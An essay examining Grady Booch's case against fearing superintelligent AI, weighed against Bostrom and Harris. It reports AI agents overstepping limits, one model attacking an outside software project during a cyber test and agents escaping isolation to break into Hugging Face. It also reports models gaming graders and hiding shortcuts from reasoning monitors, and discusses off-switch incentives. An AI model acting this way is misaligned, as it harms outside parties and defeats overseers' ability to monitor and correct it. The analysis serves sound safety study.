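# Grady Booch's case against fearing superintelligent AI

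## Booch, his 2016 talk and the argument it answered

Grady Booch (born 1955) is an American software engineer who argues that people have little reason to fear superintelligent AI. He studied at the US Air Force Academy, worked on military space projects at Vandenberg Air Force Base and, in the early 1980s, founded Rational Software with two classmates. He made his name in software design in the 1990s, when he, Ivar Jacobson and James Rumbaugh created the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for showing a software system's design. IBM bought Rational in 2003 and made Booch an IBM Fellow the same year. When the IEEE Computer Society (2016), a professional body, chose him for its Computer Pioneer Award, he was chief scientist at IBM Research for software engineering and for Watson/M, part of the company's work on its Watson AI system. He seems to have left IBM in December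 2025, though his IBM title still appears on the page for The Pragmatic Engineer's February 2026 podcast episode, *The third golden age of software engineering*.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. It would be more capable than an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is an AI as flexible and capable as a human across most tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, and Booch distrusts the term. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users intend and to act on acceptable values.

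Booch gave the fullest early statement of his view in *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, a talk of just over ten minutes at TED@IBM, an event TED staged with his employer. The TED Blog's recap, *Ingenuity starts with a spark* (2016), places the talk at the SFJAZZ Center in San Francisco on 15 November 2016, although the photo captions give the date as 16 November. TED had put the talk online by mid-February 2017.

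In Oxide and Friends' podcast episode *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch* (2026), Booch recalled that he gave the TED talk because he was "annoyed at the book that Bostrom wrote" and wanted to tell people what he thought instead. He dated the talk to "2014-ish", but he gave it in 2016. His host had just mentioned a conversation from 2014, and Booch took him to mean the talk. The host was probably referring to the interview that Danaylov (2014) published that February, *Enjoy the beauty of what you’re doing but also take responsibility!*

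### Bostrom's argument, and Booch's version of it

The book was *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Its core argument builds on two theses about how intelligence relates to motivation, which Bostrom (2012) had defended in *The superintelligent will*.

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It could outthink every physicist and general alive and still have that goal. Greater intelligence would make it better at making paperclips without making the goal seem silly to it, because it could only judge the goal silly by the standard of other goals.

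According to the instrumental convergence thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. The book lists surviving, keeping current goals unchanged, getting smarter, improving technology and gaining resources. The paperclip machine resists being switched off because it can't make paperclips while off, not because it fears death.

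Neither thesis implies a catastrophe by itself. Bostrom's book adds the claim that the first superintelligence might gain such a lead over everyone else that it could shape the future to suit its goals. Those goals need not resemble human ones, and a crude goal is easier to build in than the whole of human morality. For most crude goals, the machine would have reason to gather resources without limit and to remove whatever might stop it, and humans both control resources and might try to stop it. Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, though not a certain one, and that people would have to work to avoid it.

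Booch summarizes Bostrom's argument in about sixteen seconds. As he tells it, the "basic argument" is that AI systems will develop "an insatiable thirst for information", will perhaps learn how to learn, and will eventually discover that they may have goals contrary to human needs. He admits that there is much more to the argument than he has time to cover.

Booch's summary is poor even for one that lasts sixteen seconds. It omits the orthogonality thesis, and so the reason for worrying about goals at all. He describes a machine that starts out harmless and acquires bad goals as a by-product of learning, whereas Bostrom's machine can be dangerous without its goal ever changing, because its makers gave it the wrong one. Booch also reduces instrumental convergence to a drive for information, which he makes the origin of the danger. In Bostrom's scheme, that drive would be one of many means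 to an end, alongside resources and self-preservation.

One passage in the book comes close to what Booch describes. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it does this by being helpful. Once it is clever enough, it discovers that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. A discovery can therefore bring on the disaster, but what the AI discovers is a new way to pursue the same goal.

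To answer Bostrom's argument, Booch has to show either that the people who build AI systems will reliably give them the right goals, or that a system with the wrong goals could not do much harm. To his credit, he attempts both in the talk. It would not be enough to say that nobody has any reason to expect learning machines to turn against people of their own accord, because Bostrom's argument does not depend on that.

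### The talk, from HAL to the off switch

Booch begins with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which puts the mission ahead of the lives of its crew. He loved the film as a boy. He acknowledges that HAL reflects a fear of being subjugated by an unfeeling machine, but he thinks the fear is unfounded.

Booch then describes a design problem he had been working on, connected with NASA's plans for Mars. Flights to the Moon can rely on mission control in Houston, but a signal to Mars takes thirteen minutes on average, which is too long if something goes wrong. A sensible design therefore puts mission control inside the spacecraft. The plan also sends humanoid robots ahead to build facilities and later to work alongside the scientists. Booch realised he needed something very like HAL, without the homicidal tendencies. He insists that this is a modest ambition, because he wants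 "a simple brain" that offers the illusion of intelligence and has no interest in building a sentient machine.

To address whether anyone can build such a machine, Booch lists what machines can already do. They can predict equipment failures from streams of data, converse in natural language, recognise objects and emotions, play games and read lips. They can also set goals, carry out plans to meet them and learn along the way. He says that giving machines a theory of mind, a grasp of what others think and feel, is something "we are learning to do", and that giving them an ethical and moral foundation is something "we must learn how to do".

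Booch concedes more in this list than his breezy delivery suggests. Bostrom's argument requires a system that sets goals and plans towards them, and Booch says such a system exists. Ethics is the only item he puts wholly in the future, yet less than a minute later it is his first reason for not fearing such an AI. He is not afraid "because it will eventually embody some of our values", which people pass on when they teach a system with examples instead of programming it.

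Between the two, he recalls earlier fears that cars would destroy the family, telephones would destroy civil conversation and writing would destroy memory. Booch allows that each fear was "true to a degree" but says the technologies still extended human experience. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because none of those fears involved a technology pursuing its own goals.

Booch next asks about misuse by rogue agents such as "some well-funded nongovernment organization". He replies that he does not fear AI in the hands of a lone wolf, because training such a system takes far more resources than an individual has, and adds that "we'll certainly see them coming". His reply does not address the well-funded organisation he asked about.

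Booch doesn't mention Bostrom until more than seven minutes into the talk, when he names Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as Bostrom's supporters. "Super knowing is very different than super doing," Booch objects. HAL was dangerous because it controlled the whole ship, and a superintelligence would need the same control over the whole world, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Booch says nobody is building such a machine. It would also have to compete with human economies for resources, and "we can always unplug them". The point about resources is an odd reassurance, because Booch treats the competition as an obstacle for the machine, while Bostrom sees it as the way people get hurt.

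Booch ends the talk by arguing that worrying now about superintelligence is "a dangerous distraction" from questions that computing already raises: how to organise society as the need for human labour shrinks, how to spread education while respecting differences, how to improve health care, and how to reach the stars.

People who shared or summarised the talk tended to lose sight of whom it was answering. TED's blurb for the video, *Don't fear superintelligent AI* (2017), describes the fears as "sci-fi induced". The TED Blog's recap mentions Musk, Hawking and two films but not Bostrom. *Should You Fear AI?*, a post by the public-radio programme Philosophy Talk, also omits Bostrom when it summarises the talk and asks whether Booch was too optimistic. Viewers who found the talk through any of these would have expected an engineer to correct fears that came from films.

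### Sam Harris's case for worry

Five months earlier, in June 2016, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris had argued the opposite case at TEDSummit. The video was online before Booch spoke. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, called it "recently released" on 7 October. Booch, however, was answering Bostrom. He does not mention Harris, and neither do TED's blurb, the TED Blog's recap or the Philosophy Talk post.

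Harris's argument in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* is tidier than Booch's. He says that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming must reject at least one of three assumptions.

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Brains are made of atoms and have general intelligence, which Harris describes as an ability to think flexibly across multiple domains, so other arrangements of atoms could have it too.
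2. People will keep improving their machines. Intelligence is too valuable for them to stop, and only something like a nuclear war or a global pandemic could make them.
3. Humans do not stand at or near the peak of possible intelligence. There is plenty of room above John von Neumann, the mathematician whom Harris offers as one of the cleverest people who ever lived.

Harris argues that a machine would not have to be smarter than people if it were fast enough. He imagines one that is only as smart as a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but runs a million times faster, because electronic circuits are that much faster than biochemical ones. In a week it would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work. He adds that machines smarter than people will start to improve themselves, which he calls an "intelligence explosion", a phrase borrowed from I. J. Good. The blog post *Reading Speculations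 Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes the passage from Good's 1964 paper. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design even better machines. It would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That proviso is the weak spot in Harris's case too. His three assumptions, if true, show that superintelligence will arrive, but not that it will be dangerous. He therefore adds that machines far more competent than people could destroy us over "the slightest divergence" between their goals and ours. He compares this to how people treat ants. They do not hate ants, and will step over them on the pavement, but they wipe out a colony without a qualm when they want to put up a building. The analogy illustrates the danger of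 indifference, but it does not show how likely a divergence is or why a slight one should be fatal. Bostrom tries to answer those questions with his two theses.

Booch and Harris disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because they have different machines in mind. Booch describes a shipboard assistant and reassures his audience that it will not be sentient, while Harris describes a mind that redesigns itself and says it makes no difference whether it is conscious. Booch says Skynet will never happen, but Harris had already called armies of malicious robots a caricature of the worry. Booch does not contest any of Harris's three assumptions or mention self-improvement, and Harris does not discuss off switches.

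Booch and Harris do disagree about timing. Booch thinks it is a mistake to worry "now", though he gives no date for superintelligence in the talk (he has since put human-level AI generations away). Harris calls any appeal to the time horizon "a total non sequitur", because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. He borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's analogy that people would not relax if aliens wrote to say they would land in fifty years. Harris is right that a distant danger can still be real, but he does not consider that the distance may affect how much anyone can usefully do about it today.

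Booch and Harris also disagree about power, and here Booch has found a real gap in Harris's argument. Harris moves from a machine that thinks very fast to one that could wage war "with unprecedented power", and he says nothing about the steps between. Booch asks for those steps in his line about knowing and doing, and Bostrom tries to supply them in his book.

Harris and Booch discuss different versions of the idea that machines will share human values. Harris argues against a version in which machines "can't help but share our values" because people graft them onto their own brains. He answers that a free-standing superintelligence is probably easier to build than one joined seamlessly to a human mind, and that companies and governments in a race will do the easier thing first. That may be so, but it doesn't address Booch's version, in which machines acquire the values through training.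 Harris ends by calling for something like a Manhattan Project to head off an arms race and to work out how to build AI "aligned with our interests". Booch also said that people must still learn how to give machines a moral foundation, but he expected them to learn it in the ordinary course of teaching machines their jobs.

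## Does teaching a machine give it human values?

Booch's first reason for not fearing superintelligence is that machines will pick up values from the people who teach them. The argument takes up about a minute of the talk and has five steps.

1. Engineers don't write out the behaviour of such a system as rules. They teach it with examples.
2. Teaching needs ground truth, meaning the examples and labels that count as correct during training.
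3. Whoever chooses the ground truth puts their own values into it.
4. The system therefore takes on some of those values.
5. People can therefore trust the system as much as a well-trained human, or more.

The first two steps have held up well since 2016. The leading AI systems are now large language models. Developers train these models rather than programming honesty into them line by line. The models first learn to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, and developers usually then train them further to follow instructions.

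The later steps depend on Booch's three examples, which don't all support the same conclusion. In TED's transcript, he says he would teach a system to recognise flowers by showing it thousands "of the kinds I like". His choice of pictures reflects his taste, but the trained system would pick out his favourite flowers without liking any of them. He would teach a system Go by having it play thousands of games and learn to tell a good game from a bad one. This system would act on what it had learned, since it would play to win. But the rules of Go define winning completely, so the teacher can hardly reward the wrong thing. Only his third example, a legal assistant, involves a moral value, and the law has no such complete definition of success.

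Booch admits that people must still learn how to give machines a moral foundation, which is hard to reconcile with this argument. If teaching a machine anything also gave it values, engineers would have nothing special to learn. Otherwise, the fourth step needs a method that Booch doesn't have. The most charitable reading is that he says machines will "eventually" embody some human values because he expects engineers to find the method. His first reason is then a forecast about research, and he offers no evidence for it.

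### The legal assistant

Booch says that when he teaches the assistant a body of law, he is also "fusing with it the sense of mercy and justice" in that law. Suppose a law firm trains the assistant on past rulings from a country's criminal courts. The firm gives the system the facts of each case and adjusts it until its predictions match the judges' decisions as closely as possible.

The system would gain real knowledge of mercy as courts practise it. It would learn that a first offence, a guilty plea or a sick child at home tends to bring a lighter sentence, and how judges explain their leniency. It might predict when a judge will be lenient better than most young lawyers can.

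However, two judges can decide the same facts differently, and both decisions would go into the data as correct. The rulings also don't determine the assistant's purpose, since a firm could use the same system to help a judge grant mercy, a defence lawyer ask for it or a prosecutor oppose it. Many acts of mercy never produce a ruling, such as when a shopkeeper decides not to call the police or a prosecutor drops a case, so a system trained only on rulings would not learn from them.

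The system would learn past judges' bias as if it were correct. Suppose that judges jailed 60 of every 100 defendants from one district and 40 of every 100 from another, for the same offence in the same circumstances. The system would score best by reproducing the gap. Deleting the district from the files might not help, because a defendant's school or employer can reveal it. The labels accurately record what judges did, but the firm wanted to teach what judges ought to do. To remove the bias, someone has to mark some of the old rulings as wrong, using a standard that comes from outside the labels.

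Booch could reasonably reply, though he doesn't, that the law contains reasons as well as outcomes. Judges explain their decisions, dissent and overrule one another, and a large enough collection of legal writing includes plenty of criticism of old injustices. A language model trained on all of it would learn the arguments against the bias along with the bias. The objection is therefore weaker against today's systems than against one that only matches the facts of a case to a sentence. But a model that can reproduce both might act on either.

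### Knowing a value and acting on it

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could understand mercy perfectly and still have a goal that mercy doesn't serve. HAL could have known the value of human life and put the mission first anyway. This was a thought experiment when Booch gave his talk, but researchers can now test something like it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did so after an incident in July 2026. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026),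 and it ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work up to the point of attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model carry on with its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. With about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with its task, it attacked just as often, and with all 16 clarifications it attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

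This weakens Booch's fourth step. The model had learned the lesson well enough to give the right answer when asked, but knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee acting on it. A law student can likewise pass an ethics exam and later steal from clients.

While working, though, Mythos 5 often wrote, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was a simulated character, so this isn't a clear case of a machine that knows it is doing wrong and doesn't care. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured whatever reasoning gets a task finished, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect. The model may well have been somewhat disposed against harming people but more strongly disposed to complete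 its task.

Booch could point to another part of the same study, in which the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each attempted the last step of an attack on an outsider. When a model stopped before that step, the researchers looked for an explanation in its written reasoning.

| Model | Maker | Runs with an attempted final step | Main reason for stopping |
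|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
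| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 almost stopped attacking, which is what Booch would expect if people are learning how to teach. But the later models were also much better at recognizing alignment tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values rather than from models behaving well because they suspect a test. Anthropic and the institute disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

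OpenAI's models went the other way, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for the more capable GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results from its tools were fabricated. Of the two zeros in the table, Opus 5.5's is more reassuring. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which looks like acting on a value, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something blocked it.

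### Rewarding the wrong thing

Much of a language model's later training works by reward. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns whatever earns a high score, which may not be what the developers intended. A model that is rewarded when its code passes tests can learn to write code that recognises the tests instead of code that works. Researchers call this reward hacking.

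*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts dropped by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

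Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the real number of shortcuts rose in proportion, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the model's reasoning in view, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions.

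Google's engineers wanted to teach the model not to cheat, but they taught it not to mention cheating. In Booch's terms, the values in the ground truth differed from the teacher's own. His legal assistant could go wrong in the same way. If senior partners gave higher marks to drafts with moving passages about mercy, the assistant would learn to write such passages, and its recommendations might be as harsh as before. Google's engineers caught their mistake in a setting where they could count shortcuts, but failures of mercy would be harder to count.

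### Whose values?

Booch himself raised another problem in 2023, in a published conversation with Gary Marcus, a scientist and writer who shares his doubts about large language models. Marcus suggested that the world might be safer if people could instil values directly in AI. He disliked how much depends on what happens to be in a training set, and said he doesn't leave his children's moral development to chance. Booch agreed that such AI could help, then asked, "But, whose values?" He said that if he and Marcus were leaders in the Chinese government, they would be having a very different conversation.

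In the 2016 talk, Booch spoke of "our values", as if everyone in the audience had the same ones. The first four steps of his argument apply just as well to any teacher. A government could train an AI legal assistant on the rulings of its political courts and get a machine with that government's sense of justice. According to the fifth step, people should trust that machine. Better teaching would make it follow the government's values more closely, but would give other people no more reason to trust it.

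Another difficulty is that, unlike the flowers Booch's imagined teacher picks to show a machine, the sentences used to train a large language model aren't each chosen by someone. The model therefore learns some things that nobody chose to teach it. Marcus objected that scientists can't even inspect the collections of text that companies use.

People also need to choose values before they can say whether a machine has behaved badly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of failure in AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The failures are sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers, but plenty of people would like a machine to help a whistleblower.

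In practice, the companies that train the models make most of these choices. OpenAI publishes its own in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 revision arranges the guidance under five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and caring about those affected. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. It is franker to say that a private company sets the outer limits, and its customers' values apply within them, than to say that the values are "ours".

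The revision also moves towards Booch's idea of teaching. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company dropped much of its detailed style guidance and is looking for ways to train models to absorb the principles and the reasons behind them. It admits that its models don't yet fully live up to the Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

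The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version much like the old one, which he considered solid. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Examples meant to teach mercy can have the same problem. Almost everyone would spare a hungry child who stole a loaf, so an assistant that had seen only such cases would have learned very little about sentencing.

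### The claim that survives

Booch was right that teaching can give a machine human values that programming could not. One of Bostrom's reasons for worry was that a crude goal is easier to build in than the whole of human morality. Large language models weaken that reason because they can explain mercy and apply it to a case they have never seen, although nobody wrote them a definition. Bostrom did discuss having machines learn values, but he treated it as an unsolved problem, and getting a machine to act on the values it can explain is still unsolved.

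Booch's claim is defensible if it means that a system that learns from human examples will learn a lot about the values in them, and will often act on those values in situations like the ones it trained on. Developers have to test whether it will still do so when a long task gives it reasons to act otherwise. They can't infer this from having taught the system, and the newer Claude models show that a good test result may not settle it either.

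His fifth step assumes too much. People trust a well-trained lawyer for more than her training. She had a human upbringing before law school, and she now answers to clients, courts and a professional body that can end her career. The legal assistant in Booch's argument has only the training. For now, a sensible firm might let it draft the plea for mercy, but would have a lawyer check the draft before it went to the judge.

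## Could a superintelligence take power, or will people take it first?

Booch's second reason for not fearing superintelligence is that a machine with bad values could do little to act on them. It might know a great deal, but to threaten everyone it would need "dominion over all of our world", as HAL had over its ship. In TED's transcript, Booch says nobody is building AIs with that kind of power, such as ones that control the weather, direct the tides or command "capricious, chaotic humans". If somebody did build one, he argues, it would have to compete with human economies for resources, and people could always unplug it.

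HAL is a poor example of the first premise. It killed four of the five crew using only a small pod and the life support, and it shut the fifth out of the ship. He got back in through an emergency airlock and shut HAL down by hand, which supports Booch's point about unplugging, although he did so only after the other four had died.

A machine could gain power over people without controlling the weather or the tides, just as a dictator can rule without operating every device in his country if enough people follow his orders. In his book, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that earns money, persuades people and breaks into computers to gain the use of things that others already control. He offers these methods only as possibilities, and any of them could fail. But Booch would have to explain why they would all fail, and he only explains why nobody will give a machine control of the whole world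 at once.

Booch is probably right that nobody sets out to build a machine to run the world. But companies now sell AI agents that use browsers and command lines, and customers connect these agents to their email, code and payments. Each customer decides only about their own connection, so the agents' total access could grow very large without anyone having chosen it.

Booch's point about resources is better than it first looks, because a machine needs electricity and chips, and the people who own those can refuse to sell them. That would slow down a machine that people distrusted, but it would do little to slow one that was making its owner rich, because the owner would buy whatever it needed.

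### The lone wolf

Booch also appeals to resources in his reply about misuse. He concedes that nobody can prevent every random act of violence, but says an individual lacks the resources for the "substantial training and subtle training" that such a system requires. He contrasts this with a computer virus, which one person can release with the push of a button.

No individual can afford to train a leading AI model today, so the factual claim is true. But an individual doesn't have to train one, because some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs says the leading labs can screen how people use their models. Nobody can screen the use of open-weight models a few months behind the leading ones, or of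 copies already downloaded.

A lone wolf who downloads a model still doesn't have a superintelligence, and running thousands of copies costs more than most people have. Booch's conclusion may hold in the extreme case he was discussing, but his reason for it doesn't, because the cost he mentions is paid by whoever trains the model, not whoever misuses it.

Booch adds that "we'll certainly see them coming", because such systems are so large. But people can't tell what a model can do, or what it is doing, by looking at the data centre that houses it.

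### Would the machine let people switch it off?

Alan Turing, whom Booch paraphrases in the talk, suggested in a 1951 radio lecture that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He still thought the new danger was a reason for anxiety.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine would have reason to leave its off switch alone. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, it usually wouldn't, since it can't finish its task while off. They model an exception in which a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

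Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. The robot's choices then have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.
- Waiting for a human who errs with probability *e* is worth 0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*.

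The robot does better by waiting only if *e* is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that would otherwise act should wait only for a human who is less likely than the robot to be wrong. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, it should wait only for a human who erred less than once in a hundred decisions. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting for a perfect judge and would lose by waiting for anyone else.

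That isn't always a bad result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But it's awkward for Booch, because a superintelligence would be right more often than people about most things and might treat them all as toddlers. People would know better than the machine only about what they themselves want, so it would have to stay unsure about that. A machine that is certain of the wrong goal has as little reason to wait as one that is certain of the right goal.

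The arithmetic above is more pessimistic than the paper in one respect, because the paper assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. In other respects the model is optimistic. It assumes that the robot is already trying to benefit the human, makes only one decision, loses nothing by waiting, and can learn more only from the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

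An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because an underconfident robot is useless. The loss from underconfidence grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a follow-up, describes the requirement as a fine balance.

Engineers therefore have to make "We can always unplug them" true. So far they have had some success. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed agents inside four leading companies in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them robust against an active effort to shut them down. However, people can only make that effort if they know that something is wrong.

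### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

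OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The figures are approximate, partly because the investigators had so much material that they relied on AI to read it, using tools they describe as often unreliable.

The test had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the answers anyway, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never switched on the check that worried the agents.

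*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached Hugging Face's live systems, including five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change released to users, but the agents may have been able to make one.

OpenAI didn't anticipate the attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI ran the agents, had access to their logs and had the power to stop them, but it learned of the break-in about a week late.

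The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. No one stopped it by pulling the plug, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended then.

The break-in counts against Booch's claim that a dangerous machine would need command of everything. These agents commanded very little when they began in a closed test, with no permission to touch Hugging Face, and they used what they knew to get in anyway. Knowing how to build factories or move armies is still far from being able to do it, but a machine that knows how to get into a computer network can often do so.

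The attack was still far from dominion over the world, however. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the attack faded once their runs ended. Human mistakes also helped them. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, treats the episode as a failure to govern the agents properly and warns against inflated claims about it. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, by OpenAI, acknowledges that OpenAI's safeguards failed and says the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal prototype the company never intended to release.

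Better isolation and monitoring might well have prevented this attack, but companies would have to get them right every time, against agents that keep improving. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect security controls alone to be enough. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot", which seems fair. It wasn't a takeover, but it was a warning that Booch's talk gave people no reason to expect.

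### Billionaires and metacorporations

In his 2023 conversation with Marcus, Booch asked who would own superintelligent machines, a question he hadn't raised in 2016 when he called worry about superintelligence "a dangerous distraction." If AGI arrived within a single generation, he said, he would be delighted by the engineering but frightened by how humanity would face it. He wondered what power and rights individuals would have "in the shadow of any metacorporation" that created such a mind, whether people would treat the new minds as slaves, and whether the gap between rich and poor would widen. Booch thought all this was generations away, but he no longer told people there would be nothing to fear when it came.

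In February 2026, Booch told Oxide and Friends that he wasn't worried about superintelligence but about billionaires who want to use AI to increase their power. He compared software to nuclear weapons because both change the balance of power. His example was a programmer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, writing software that used illegally obtained tax data to find immigrants. Rock the JVM's *Grady Booch on Software Architecture, Effective Communication, and Computing* (2025) had already covered computing as a tool for subjugation.

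Booch's remedy is for developers to use their own ethics to choose what they build. This helps only while powerful people need many developers. In the same podcast, Booch praises AI coding tools because they let people build more software with less effort. A billionaire can use those tools too, and will then need fewer developers who might refuse.

Other critics have revived and sharpened the charge of distraction. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. He calls this prophecy "a strategy for power". In passages quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he says that talk of extinction drowns out people whom algorithms already harm, such as warehouse workers under constant surveillance.

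He may be right about some of those leaders' motives, but a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for its own benefit. Nor does the charge of distraction show that either danger is small, since how people should divide their attention depends on how likely and how near each danger is. People also don't always have to choose between them. A law that let outside inspectors into AI companies, for instance, would help reveal both a model that was misbehaving and an owner who was misusing it.

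The two dangers can also make each other worse. Someone who wants power has a reason to build a more capable machine before his rivals do, and to skip tests that would slow him down. The writer Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, agrees with Booch that superintelligence isn't coming, but blames a small group of companies for the harm they do in pursuing it. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent. In such a race, the people Booch fears are more likely to build a machine that acts against everyone's wishes.

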